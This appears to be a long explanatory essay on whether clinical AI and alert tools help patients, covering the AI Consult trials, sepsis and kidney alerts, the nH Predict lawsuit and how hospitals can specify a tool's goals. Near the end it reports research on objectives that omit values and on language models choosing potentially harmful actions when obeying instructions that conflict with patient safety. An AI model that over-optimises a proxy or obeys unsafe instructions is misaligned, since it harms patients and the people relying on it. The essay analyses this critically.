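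These are relative reductions. The study also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits and one treatment error per 13.9. Together, the figures imply that about 35% of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and 55% had a treatment error. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a centre for diagnostic research in San Francisco, warns that such unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the improvement.

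When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. If more than half of visits involved a treatment error but only about 4% of patients did not improve, most of the errors cannot have prevented recovery.

The physicians graded visits only from the clinicians' notes, and AI Consult comments on those same notes, so it could have improved the notes more than the care. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the visits. Its grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, larger than the reduction in the physicians' grades, perhaps because it gave better grades to notes that followed a similar model's advice. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes both GPT-4.1 and the model behind AI Consult.

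### What a trial of 9,691 patients could detect

In a randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide most of Penda's care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Research assistants who did not know the patients' groups phoned them on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians decided whose treatment had failed. Treatment counted as failed if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. The measure therefore included some errors by clinicians as well as harm to patients.

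Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase in the odds.

The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 401 saw clinicians without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose a tool cuts failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.8% at a second clinic. If 3,000 of the 4,000 patients in the tool group attend the first clinic, but only 1,000 of the 4,000 in the comparison group do, the tool group will have 98 failures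 and the comparison group will have 70. The tool will look harmful overall even though it reduced failures at both clinics.

The trial's estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's result towards the average.

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from comments on a clinician's notes. By a rough calculation based on the trial's own assumptions, if the tool really reduced failures by 23%, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant effect less than 30% of the time. By the same calculation, the researchers would have needed about 39,000 patients to raise that chance to 80%.

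The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The trial gave even less evidence about the worst outcomes. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital, and detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

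The trial's process measures gave mixed results. Reviewers who read the notes from 2,000 visits rated clinicians with the tool higher on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. The University of Birmingham reported this finding under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. However, the specific decisions that researchers counted differed little between the groups. Among patients with a fever, 42% of those seen by clinicians with the tool received correct antibiotic treatment (including none when none was needed), compared with 46% of the others. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

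AI Consult let clinicians copy its suggestions into their notes, which may explain part of the gap between the ratings and these counts. The tool may have saved money. In an analysis the researchers added after the trial, antibiotic spending was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the language model cost four cents.

### Advice that clinicians left unused

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda's clinicians used an earlier version of AI Consult that gave advice only on request. The clinician changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of the records.

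The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and clinicians at least partly adopted them in 67 of those records (58%). The clinicians' first notes raised a safety concern in 547 records, and the advice led them to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 (22%). The researchers conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

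The true difference may be smaller. The researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases of harmful advice and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then left the note unchanged could count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas adopting helpful advice meant changing the note. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

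The version in the randomised trial gave its advice automatically. Expert reviewers rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings, the most serious kind, as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, which may have limited any benefit to patients.

### One set of care plans and three yardsticks

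People who judge advice from the notes alone cannot see what the clinician failed to ask or write down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, drafted a care plan for each and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The health workers' plans did not determine treatment, so the study measured the plans' quality, not their effect on patients.

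The health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. For 95% of patients, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care.

The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, and asked academic physicians to review the notes of 59 patients.

| Yardstick | What it counted | Before the advice | After the advice | Statistically significant |
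|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | Plans with an error | 64% | 63% | No |
| Laboratory tests | Treatment that did not match the test result | 7.4% | 7.0% | No |
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | Plans with an error | 63% | 48% | Yes |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | Plans with an error | 93% | 90% | No |

The on-site physicians' assessments and the laboratory tests both indicated that the advice had little overall effect and led to unhelpful testing. The physicians judged that the number of tests unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The model's comments prompted 27 extra tests for anaemia, of which only one was positive (3.7%). About 11% of all the patients the researchers screened for anaemia tested positive, so the extra tests found fewer cases per test than testing people with symptoms at random would have.

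The results for malaria were better, since the advice led health workers to remove 30 tests that would have been negative. It also led to the removal of one that would have been positive. The model's advice in that case was to make sure the test was positive before treating the patient, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

The academic physicians saw a much larger improvement than the on-site physicians in the same 59 patients. Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because the first plan looked especially harmful or because its rating had changed a lot, so the 15-point drop does not apply to patients in general. Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians expected greater health gains from this than the on-site physicians did.

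The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the tablets, or thought that blood pressure had little to do with why they had come. The two groups could have agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether the clinic's goal was to treat that day's complaint or to prevent a stroke years later.

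Penda's reductions in error were measured by reviewing written notes, the kind of measure that gave the most favourable result in Kano. This is a reason to expect a smaller effect on patients, though the reductions may still be correct.

The Nigerian study also tested whether health workers could pick out the good advice. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the on-site physician's plan and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. If the physician's plan is the standard, they chose only slightly better than chance.

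### A kidney alert and the deaths at two hospitals

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, often causes no symptoms, and hospital staff record fewer than half of cases. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up alert in 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States. For a random half of the patients, the alert appeared when a doctor or other prescriber opened the chart. It reported the kidney injury and offered a list of standard tests to order.

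Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of the others had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. The relative risk was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13. This null result is much firmer than Penda's, because the interval excludes a reduction of more than about 7%. The researchers had judged that only a reduction of 20% would justify interrupting clinicians.

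The alert changed care a little. Staff recorded the kidney injury in 70% of patients with the alert, compared with 63% without it. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38% of patients with the alert and 35% without it, and urine tests for 17% and 15%. A hospital that measured only whether staff recognised the condition would have judged the alert a success.

Equal overall death rates concealed a difference between the hospitals.

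| Deaths within 14 days | With the alert | Without the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| All six hospitals | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

At the non-teaching hospitals, the risk of death was 82% higher with the alert, or 58% higher after adjustment for differences between the patients. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but researchers who divide their patients in enough ways will eventually find one. Before any alerts began at the two non-teaching hospitals, Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the six hospitals. They thought of grouping them by teaching status only after seeing the results, and they describe the finding as a hypothesis for further research.

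Two years before the trial, 8.6% of such patients had also died at the non-teaching hospitals, so the comparison group had not been unusually lucky. This is some evidence that the effect was real, but the researchers could not find a cause. The deaths were not explained by the extra fluids, the number of other alerts or the type of clinician who saw the alert. Clinicians may have felt obliged to do something when no action was needed, or the alert may have distracted them from more urgent problems. Teaching hospitals may also have had safeguards against mistakes, such as wrong drug doses, that the smaller hospitals lacked.

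The researchers did not ask patients for consent, partly because everyone assumed that a purely informative alert carried minimal risk. Their results are a reason to drop that assumption, even if the cause of the deaths remains unknown.

Kidney alerts had looked better in studies without random assignment. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, which reports a later trial, counts ten such studies, seven of which found that patients did better. Three earlier randomised trials found less benefit and some signs of harm. A review, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, concludes that the alerts probably do not reduce deaths by as much as 10%, although they are associated with more specialist consultations, more documentation and more dialysis.

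An alert can appear to reduce deaths because it leads staff to diagnose more mild cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 patients with kidney injury and ten of them die. After it introduces an alert, staff record another 50 mild cases, one of whom dies. The death rate falls from 10% to 7.3%, although nobody has been saved. This may have contributed to the fall in deaths at a South American hospital that introduced an alert and a set of recommended treatments. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* notes that more of the hospital's later patients had stayed at the mildest stage of kidney injury.

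### Sepsis tools linked to fewer deaths

The most favourable evidence concerns sepsis, though few researchers have looked for effects on patients. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of tools for emergency care, and only three of them examined treatment or outcomes as well as accuracy.

One of the best-known results comes from a study of TREWS, a warning system from Johns Hopkins University, in 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower for patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. Boussina and colleagues studied COMPOSER, a deep-learning model, before and after its launch in two emergency departments in San Diego. Arabi and colleagues tested a much simpler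 alert, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and consciousness, on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. A randomised trial at one hospital in Thailand measured how quickly patients received antibiotics.

| Study | What it compared | Change in care | Change in deaths | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Alerts that staff confirmed within three hours and alerts that they did not | Faster antibiotics | 3.3 points lower | Staff determined which alerts got a quick response |
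| COMPOSER | Patients after launch and before it | Full recommended treatment up 5 points | 1.9 points lower | Other changes over the same period |
| Saudi trial | Wards with the alert switched on and wards still waiting for it | More lactate tests, twice as many fluid orders | 15% lower in relative terms | Changes over time, including the pandemic |
| Thai trial | Groups with and without the alert, chosen at random | Antibiotics within an hour for 68%, against about 60% | Not the measure of success here | A single hospital |

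Nobody assigned patients in the TREWS study to a fast or slow response, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) calls it a trial. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an overwhelmed team may leave an alert unanswered and could also harm the patient in other ways.

Differences in staffing could make prompt responses to alerts appear to reduce deaths even if the alerts had no effect. Suppose 12% of flagged patients die on well-staffed shifts and 18% on overstretched ones, whether or not anyone answers the alert. Each kind of shift has 1,000 alerts, and staff promptly confirm 80% of them on well-staffed shifts and 40% on overstretched ones. With these invented figures, the death rate would be 14% among patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly and 16.5% among the rest. The TREWS researchers adjusted for many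 differences between patients, but they could not adjust for pressures that nobody recorded.

Every patient in the comparison was at a hospital that already had TREWS, so the 3.3-point difference does not measure the benefit of installing it, even if the quick response caused the whole difference. Without the software, doctors would have recognised many of the same patients themselves.

The COMPOSER study compares care with and without the software, but the fall in deaths is hard to explain by the increase in recommended treatment alone. Sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 per 100 patients, while five more patients per 100 received the full recommended treatment. If those five accounted for all the lives saved, the treatment would have prevented death in 38% of them. Yet only about 11% of the hospitals' sepsis patients would have died without the tool. The alert may also have helped in ways the study's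 treatment measure didn't capture, such as getting antibiotics an hour earlier to patients who would have had the full treatment anyway. Staffing, other sepsis programmes or a change in the patients could also have lowered the death rate.

The Saudi trial provides the strongest evidence that an alert can save lives. The alert first ran silently on every ward, then researchers switched it on for groups of wards in random order. They counted deaths in hospital within 90 days among all 60,055 patients on the wards, not only those staff had labelled septic, so diagnosing more mild cases of sepsis could not make the death rate look lower.

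Wards moved only from having no alert to having one, so the data with the alert came on average from later months. The trial ran from 2019 to 2021, and during that time the pandemic changed both the patients and their care. The researchers adjusted for time, and the result depends on that adjustment being right. Wards that used the alert also had more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, and more patients who newly needed dialysis.

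### What the favourable results have in common

All of these sepsis tools warn about a condition that doctors can treat effectively with antibiotics, which may work better when started earlier. The kidney alert reported a condition with many causes and no proven general treatment, so a doctor who received it still had to work out what was wrong and whether anything would help.

A later kidney trial supports the idea that alerts should recommend a specific action. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested alerts about particular drugs that could worsen the kidney injury. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that clinicians stopped the drugs more often and that one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. Like the harm at the non-teaching hospitals,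 this benefit is uncertain because it appeared in a subgroup. Recommending a specific action also doesn't guarantee a benefit. The hard stop on warfarin made clear exactly what clinicians should do, but it delayed treatment for four patients.

Another explanation is that clinicians helped to design the successful tools. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* considers this a major reason TREWS did better than Epic's sepsis model, but acknowledges that they also differed in training data, prediction target and institutional support. AI Consult is a counterexample. Penda developed it with its own clinicians, revised it repeatedly and encouraged them to use it, yet the trial found no clear benefit to patients. Clinicians' involvement may make a tool easier to use without making its advice more useful for patients' recovery.

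The Saudi result also suggests that hospitals don't need a sophisticated model, because its alert used three routine observations. A simple rule can save lives if it finds patients whom staff often miss but can treat.

### Wrong objective, small effect or short follow-up

When a trial finds no significant benefit, the tool may have been designed to improve the wrong outcome, the effect may have been too small to detect, or the researchers may have stopped measuring too soon. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the rest of the data.

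Most improvements in process would have a small effect on patients' outcomes. In the Thai trial, about eight more patients per 100 received antibiotics within an hour. Suppose that receiving them this early lowers a patient's risk of death by two percentage points. The alert would prevent about one death per 600 patients. If 15% of patients normally die, a trial would need well over a million patients to detect the difference reliably. That effect could still be worthwhile if the alert is cheap and causes few interruptions. A hospital might reasonably rely on the process measure if other research had shown that the treatment works.

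That reasoning depends on the link between the process and the outcome, which is fairly strong for giving antibiotics to someone with sepsis and weak for writing "acute kidney injury" in a chart. The kidney trial was large enough to detect a useful effect and measured deaths and dialysis directly, so the most plausible explanation for its result is that the alert had the wrong objective. It made staff more aware of the condition but did not show them how to make patients better.

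Penda's result is harder to interpret. The confidence interval includes a worthwhile benefit, so the effect may have been too small for the trial to detect. Correcting the notes may also have been partly the wrong objective, because it does little for patients who would recover anyway, and treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients in both groups.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that 14 days may have been too short to see some benefits. Better treatment of high blood pressure, for example, would take years to prevent heart attacks and strokes. But clinicians would first have to find and treat more people, and there was no sign that they did. Among adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure, 23 of 132 in the group with the tool started treatment, compared with 36 of 153 in the group without it. Longer follow-up of the same patients would therefore be unlikely to show this benefit.

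## How to find out what an institution wants a tool to do

The physicians in Kano may have rated the same care plans differently because they disagreed about the clinic's goal. Hospitals have many disagreements like this, and few have a single stated goal that a developer can look up. The table shows what different groups may want from one sepsis alert, and how each group could get something close to it even if no more patients survived.

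| Group | What it may want | What could satisfy it without saving lives |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Fewer deaths and a good result on the federal sepsis measure | Better records of treatment that patients were already getting |
| Nurses and doctors | News of patients they would have missed, with few interruptions | Fewer alerts, including fewer correct ones |
| Patients | Survival, without needless drugs and tests | Fast treatment, whether or not they have an infection |
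| Payers | Shorter stays and fewer expensive complications | Earlier discharge, including for people who need longer care |
| Vendor | Hospitals that buy the software and keep it | A high AUROC in a favourable test |

Without a model, an institution can leave conflicts between its aims unresolved for years. Liu and colleagues give the example of housing vouchers, where the priority rules favour both people with local ties and people in poor health, among other aims. Staff can weigh these aims case by case, but a predictive model needs a label, so someone has to decide what the model should predict. If a hospital doesn't decide this for a tool it buys, it is relying on the vendor's decision.

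Staff who don't share the chosen aim can ignore the tool. In a large pilot that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers software that recommended an employment programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers mostly ignored it.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

The conflict between payers and patients has reached court in a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, uses it for members of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. In November 2023, members and the families of deceased members sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota.

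The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. Potter (2026), a critic of health insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs say the company had promised that medical staff would review claims but used nH Predict instead. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members therefore paid too much for their insurance.

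According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict's estimate is a planning aid that helps families and staff prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care. It also helps naviHealth's care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility. A coordinator may extend coverage but not end it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria and, the company says, do not rely on nH Predict.

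Much of both accounts could be true. Even if a physician decides every denial, the software can shorten stays by influencing how early and how often someone asks whether the patient should leave. If physicians wrongly end coverage in 5% of reviews, a patient reviewed four times has about a 19% chance of losing coverage by mistake.

Staff targets could have a stronger effect. Potter reports that internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, few recoveries would be predictable enough to meet it. If it applied to an employee's average, other patients' stays would have to be shorter to offset one patient's extra week. In either case, the target would turn a forecast based on similar patients into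 a limit on a patient's stay.

The most quoted figure in the case, a 90% error rate, is weak evidence of how often denials were wrong. It comes from the plaintiffs' claim that about 0.2% of patients appealed and about 90% of the denials they appealed were reversed. Of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody reconsidered the other 99,800, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from under 1% to nearly 100%. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. The figure also concerns coverage decisions, so it does not measure how well the software predicts length of stay.

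The rise in denials is also hard to interpret. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Fierce Healthcare's account of a Senate staff report, *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. But naviHealth had been working for UnitedHealthcare since July 2019, so the start of that work alone cannot explain a doubling after 2020. The company replied that the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored Medicare criteria that require closer scrutiny of such care.

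Fierce Healthcare also reports that by December 2022 the insurer had a working group on using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and win. An insurer could train such a model on the same label whether it wanted to correct bad denials before issuing them or only to avoid denying patients who would appeal.

Lower spending is a legitimate aim. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to reduce costs, and that regulators expect insurers to cut medically unnecessary care. The dispute is over what happens when that aim conflicts with a patient's recovery. The court may never resolve this, because it has ruled that federal law bars most of the plaintiffs' claims. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith, depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians"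 would decide.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) shows where to look for a tool's purpose. The court told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on what nH Predict's developers wanted to achieve, whether they designed it to replace physicians, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth for post-acute claims, and how it evaluated the relevant staff. It did not require the source code or the data. A hospital could ask a vendor for similar documents before signing a contract.

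In late 2026 the case was still far from trial. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September a magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add a new defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The defence relies on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December for the plaintiffs to ask to represent all affected members, and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. The judge has since asked both sides to propose extensions, so those dates may change. UnitedHealth denies any liability, and no court has decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgement.

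### From a decision to a list of tolerable errors

A hospital can uncover such conflicts before it buys or builds anything. The most useful first step is to name the decision it wants to change. This should be as specific as "decide which ward patients a nurse should examine before the next round", rather than a general aim such as "use AI to improve sepsis care". Liu and colleagues use a logic model, a diagram from programme evaluation that connects an organisation's resources to its activities and then to short-term and long-term results. Drawing one can show that the hospital needs something other than a prediction. For example, if two nurses cover ten wards at night, adding a third may save more lives than ranking the patients better.

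The hospital then names the person who will act and checks that they have the time and authority to do it. After launch, Duke's team had to change who received its sepsis calls. The team might have avoided this by asking a charge nurse beforehand whether she could pass on every message.

The next step is to check the label. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide by Obermeyer and colleagues, recommends that organisations write down the ideal target and the actual target of every algorithm they use. The ideal target is what the algorithm should predict to serve the decision, and the actual target is the variable it does predict. In the care-management programme, the ideal target was the need for extra care and the actual target was cost. The organisation then checks whether patients from different groups who have the same score also have the same level of the ideal target. The playbook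 also recommends making a named person responsible for the organisation's algorithms.

*Ground(less) Truth* makes the comparison more formal with a causal diagram that also includes the decision, because some decisions change the true outcome and its proxy in different ways. Joining a treatment programme, for example, can make a patient healthier and her care more expensive. For each candidate label, a hospital can therefore ask whether a patient could have the label without the illness, whether she could have the illness without the label, and whether treating her would change either one.

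Abstract questions about goals tend to get agreeable answers, so it helps to ask users about particular patients. For example, a patient may have a high sepsis score even though a doctor started antibiotics an hour ago. If the nurses don't want that alert, the label should leave out patients who are already receiving treatment. Users could also be asked about a dying patient who has chosen comfort care only and develops pneumonia, or a patient with a fast pulse after surgery and an 8% risk of sepsis at 3 a.m., when one nurse is covering two wards. Nurses may want an alert about the surgical patient at noon but not at night, which a single threshold cannot provide. Asking managers about the same cases separately will show where they and the nurses disagree. The workarounds staff already use are another source of cases.

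Finally, before anyone sees the model's results, the hospital records how many false alarms it will accept for each case the model catches, and what share of cases it will accept missing.

Researchers have tested parts of this process. Obermeyer and colleagues compared candidate labels on past records, and in the survey about real sepsis cases, clinicians said they would have started treatment well before the label's onset time. Asking about tolerable errors has worked less well, since the thresholds people gave for ovarian surgery differed widely. The logic model remains a proposal for hospital AI. None of this work compared hospitals that took these steps with hospitals that did not, so nobody knows how much the steps improve hospitals' tools, let alone patients' health.

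### A written specification for a sepsis tool

If the hospital writes the answers down, it can check the tool against them. In *stratum-eval*, Farooq proposes a document that states a model's use, acceptable error rates, whom its writers consulted, when it expires and what would end its use sooner. He tried it on a sepsis model built from the intensive-care records of 100 patients. The document allowed the model to miss 15% of cases and to raise false alarms for 25% of patients without sepsis. It named an attending physician as the only person consulted and acknowledged that no patients had been.

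The trial run shows why such a document is useful and how easily a developer can depart from it. In 35 test stays, the model missed 4 of 14 sepsis cases (29%), including 3 of 7 among men, and the written limit on missed cases made the breach obvious. The model raised only 2 false alarms in the 21 stays without sepsis (10%), well under the limit for false alarms, so a lower threshold might have met both limits. Farooq had chosen the threshold with Youden's index, which does not account for the limits in the document.

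The label did not match the stated use either. The document describes a model that predicts the onset of sepsis within 24 hours. The code labeled a patient as having sepsis if she received certain antibiotics and had an abnormal kidney test or consciousness score in her first 24 hours in intensive care. The model received the same kidney test and consciousness score as inputs, so it could partly recalculate the label rather than predict it. Its AUROC of 0.91 is therefore weak evidence that it can give early warning of sepsis.

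The table is an invented specification for a general hospital. The last column gives objections that the hospital's staff or vendor might raise.

| Item | Specification | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer deaths among adults on general wards, through earlier treatment of sepsis | Executives also want a better result on the federal sepsis measure |
| User | The rapid response nurse on duty | Ward nurses know the patients better |
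| Action | Read the chart and examine the patient within 30 minutes, then call the ward doctor if infection seems likely | Doctors may want an automatic order for antibiotics |
| Label | Sepsis-3 within 12 hours, counting only scores from before anyone orders antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test | The vendor's published accuracy uses an easier test |
| Excluded patients | Children, patients in intensive care, patients already receiving treatment for infection, and those who have chosen comfort care only | Some treated patients are on the wrong antibiotic |
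| Tolerated errors | At most nine false alarms per correct alert, and at most 40% of cases missed | Nurses would accept four false alarms, and infection specialists 19 |
| Outcome to be measured | Deaths within 90 days among all adults on the wards, with antibiotic use and bowel infections as possible harms | One hospital may have too few deaths to detect a benefit |
| Owner | The chief nurse, who can switch the alerts off | The IT department runs the software and pays for it |
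| Expiry date | 1 December 2027, or sooner if the model, the laboratory tests or the definition of sepsis changes | The vendor's contract runs for three years |

Evidence could settle some of these objections. The hospital can time the nurses to see whether 30 minutes is realistic, and count the patients on the wrong antibiotic whom the exclusions would leave out. More data will not produce agreement on how many false alarms are tolerable, so someone with the authority has to choose the number, and the specification records who chose it.

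Counting only scores from before the first order directs the tool at patients it could help, but the label is still the weakest part because it leaves out anyone whose sepsis nobody recognised. To find those patients, the hospital could have doctors review the charts of some patients who died without a sepsis diagnosis, but this is slow and would depend on the doctors' opinions.

The line stating the goal matters most when aims conflict. Under this specification, the tool would fail if its alerts improved the federal measure but not survival. Executives who would keep the tool anyway should say so before the hospital adopts it, because they would be buying it for a different purpose.

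### Incomplete contracts and left-out values

No specification will cover every patient. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) argues that a designer cannot write a complete objective for an AI system, just as two companies cannot write a contract that provides for every event. Contracts work anyway because courts, customs and shared understanding supply the missing terms. A temporary nurse told only to "watch for sepsis" knows not to wake a dying patient for blood tests, but a model lacks this background knowledge unless someone builds it in.

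The nH Predict case depends on missing terms of this sort. The surviving claims involve a duty of good faith, which courts read into a contract whether or not anyone wrote it down. The plaintiffs can invoke this duty against UnitedHealth, but it does not apply to a length-of-stay estimate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) show in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* what can happen when an objective omits something people value. In their model, people value L attributes of the world, and true value rises with each of them, but the system's objective rewards only J of them, where J is smaller than L. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so past some point the system can improve the rewarded ones only by taking resources from the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising any such objective will make true value arbitrarily low.

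For example, suppose a hospital has 100 nurse-hours a day, and the true value of its care is the hours spent on sepsis alerts multiplied by the hours spent on everything else. Suppose also that a manager rewards only the hours spent on alerts.

| Hours on alerts | Hours on everything else | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

Moving from 20 hours to 50 helps patients, so the manager would seem from early results to have found a good measure. Each hour beyond 50 does harm, even though the measure keeps improving.

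The result depends on three assumptions. The omitted attributes must need the same limited resources as the rewarded ones, which is realistic for nurses' time but not for everything a hospital values. Losing the last of an attribute must hurt far more than losing a little of it when there is plenty. Optimisation must also continue without correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by updating the objective as they go, or by having the system leave the omitted attributes unchanged. An expiry date on a specification is a crude way to force updates to the objective.

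The comparison with hospital software fails at an important point, because a risk score does not pursue a goal. Epic's sepsis model calculates a number from a patient's chart, and would calculate the same number if nobody read it. It does not try to raise the number of alerts or its own AUROC. Training fits the model to its label, but the finished model does nothing to make the label come true. People do most of the optimising in a hospital, for example when a manager tightens a target or a vendor selects the most flattering test. So the theorem is better read as a warning about how an institution rewards its staff and suppliers than as a description of the software.

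### When part of the goal is a written instruction

Language-model tools fit the comparison somewhat better. They still don't necessarily pursue goals of their own, but they respond to instructions, so a hospital can write part of its specification into the tool. For example, the hospital can tell an assistant to check a dose before recommending it, or to call a doctor when a request seems unsafe.

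A study led by researchers at Mount Sinai, published in September 2026, tested how much a sentence or two of this kind can help. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the design. The researchers gave 20 models with downloadable weights 601 cases in which an instruction could conflict with a patient's safety, and had them choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Of these, 501 were variations on 50 invented templates, and 100 came from a database of real hospital records. In some runs, the researchers added a brief reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else.

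The reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. They made explicit a term that a clinician would have taken for granted, which filled a gap in an incomplete contract. The improvement across so many models suggests that some of their unsafe choices came from obeying the instruction and not from a lack of medical knowledge. But about six in ten of the potentially harmful choices remained, so adding a rule to the instructions did not ensure that the models followed it.

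The study used prepared multiple-choice cases, and the researchers call it a proof of concept that does not estimate risk in working hospitals. They produced more than 10 million outputs by running the same cases many times under different conditions. When they ran a case ten times under the same conditions, all ten answers fell into the same category 80.4% of the time. Otherwise the category changed between runs, sometimes from safe to potentially harmful. A hospital that tests new wording only once per case may therefore approve an instruction that fails the next time a clinician asks.

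## How to check that a deployed tool serves its purpose

Once a hospital has written down what it wants from a tool, it can check it in stages. It can run the tool on past records, run it on current patients without showing clinicians the output, introduce it gradually or by random assignment, monitor it afterwards, and switch it off if it fails. The first two checks are cheap and put no patients at risk, but they cannot show how clinicians will respond or whether patients will do better.

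### Testing on past records

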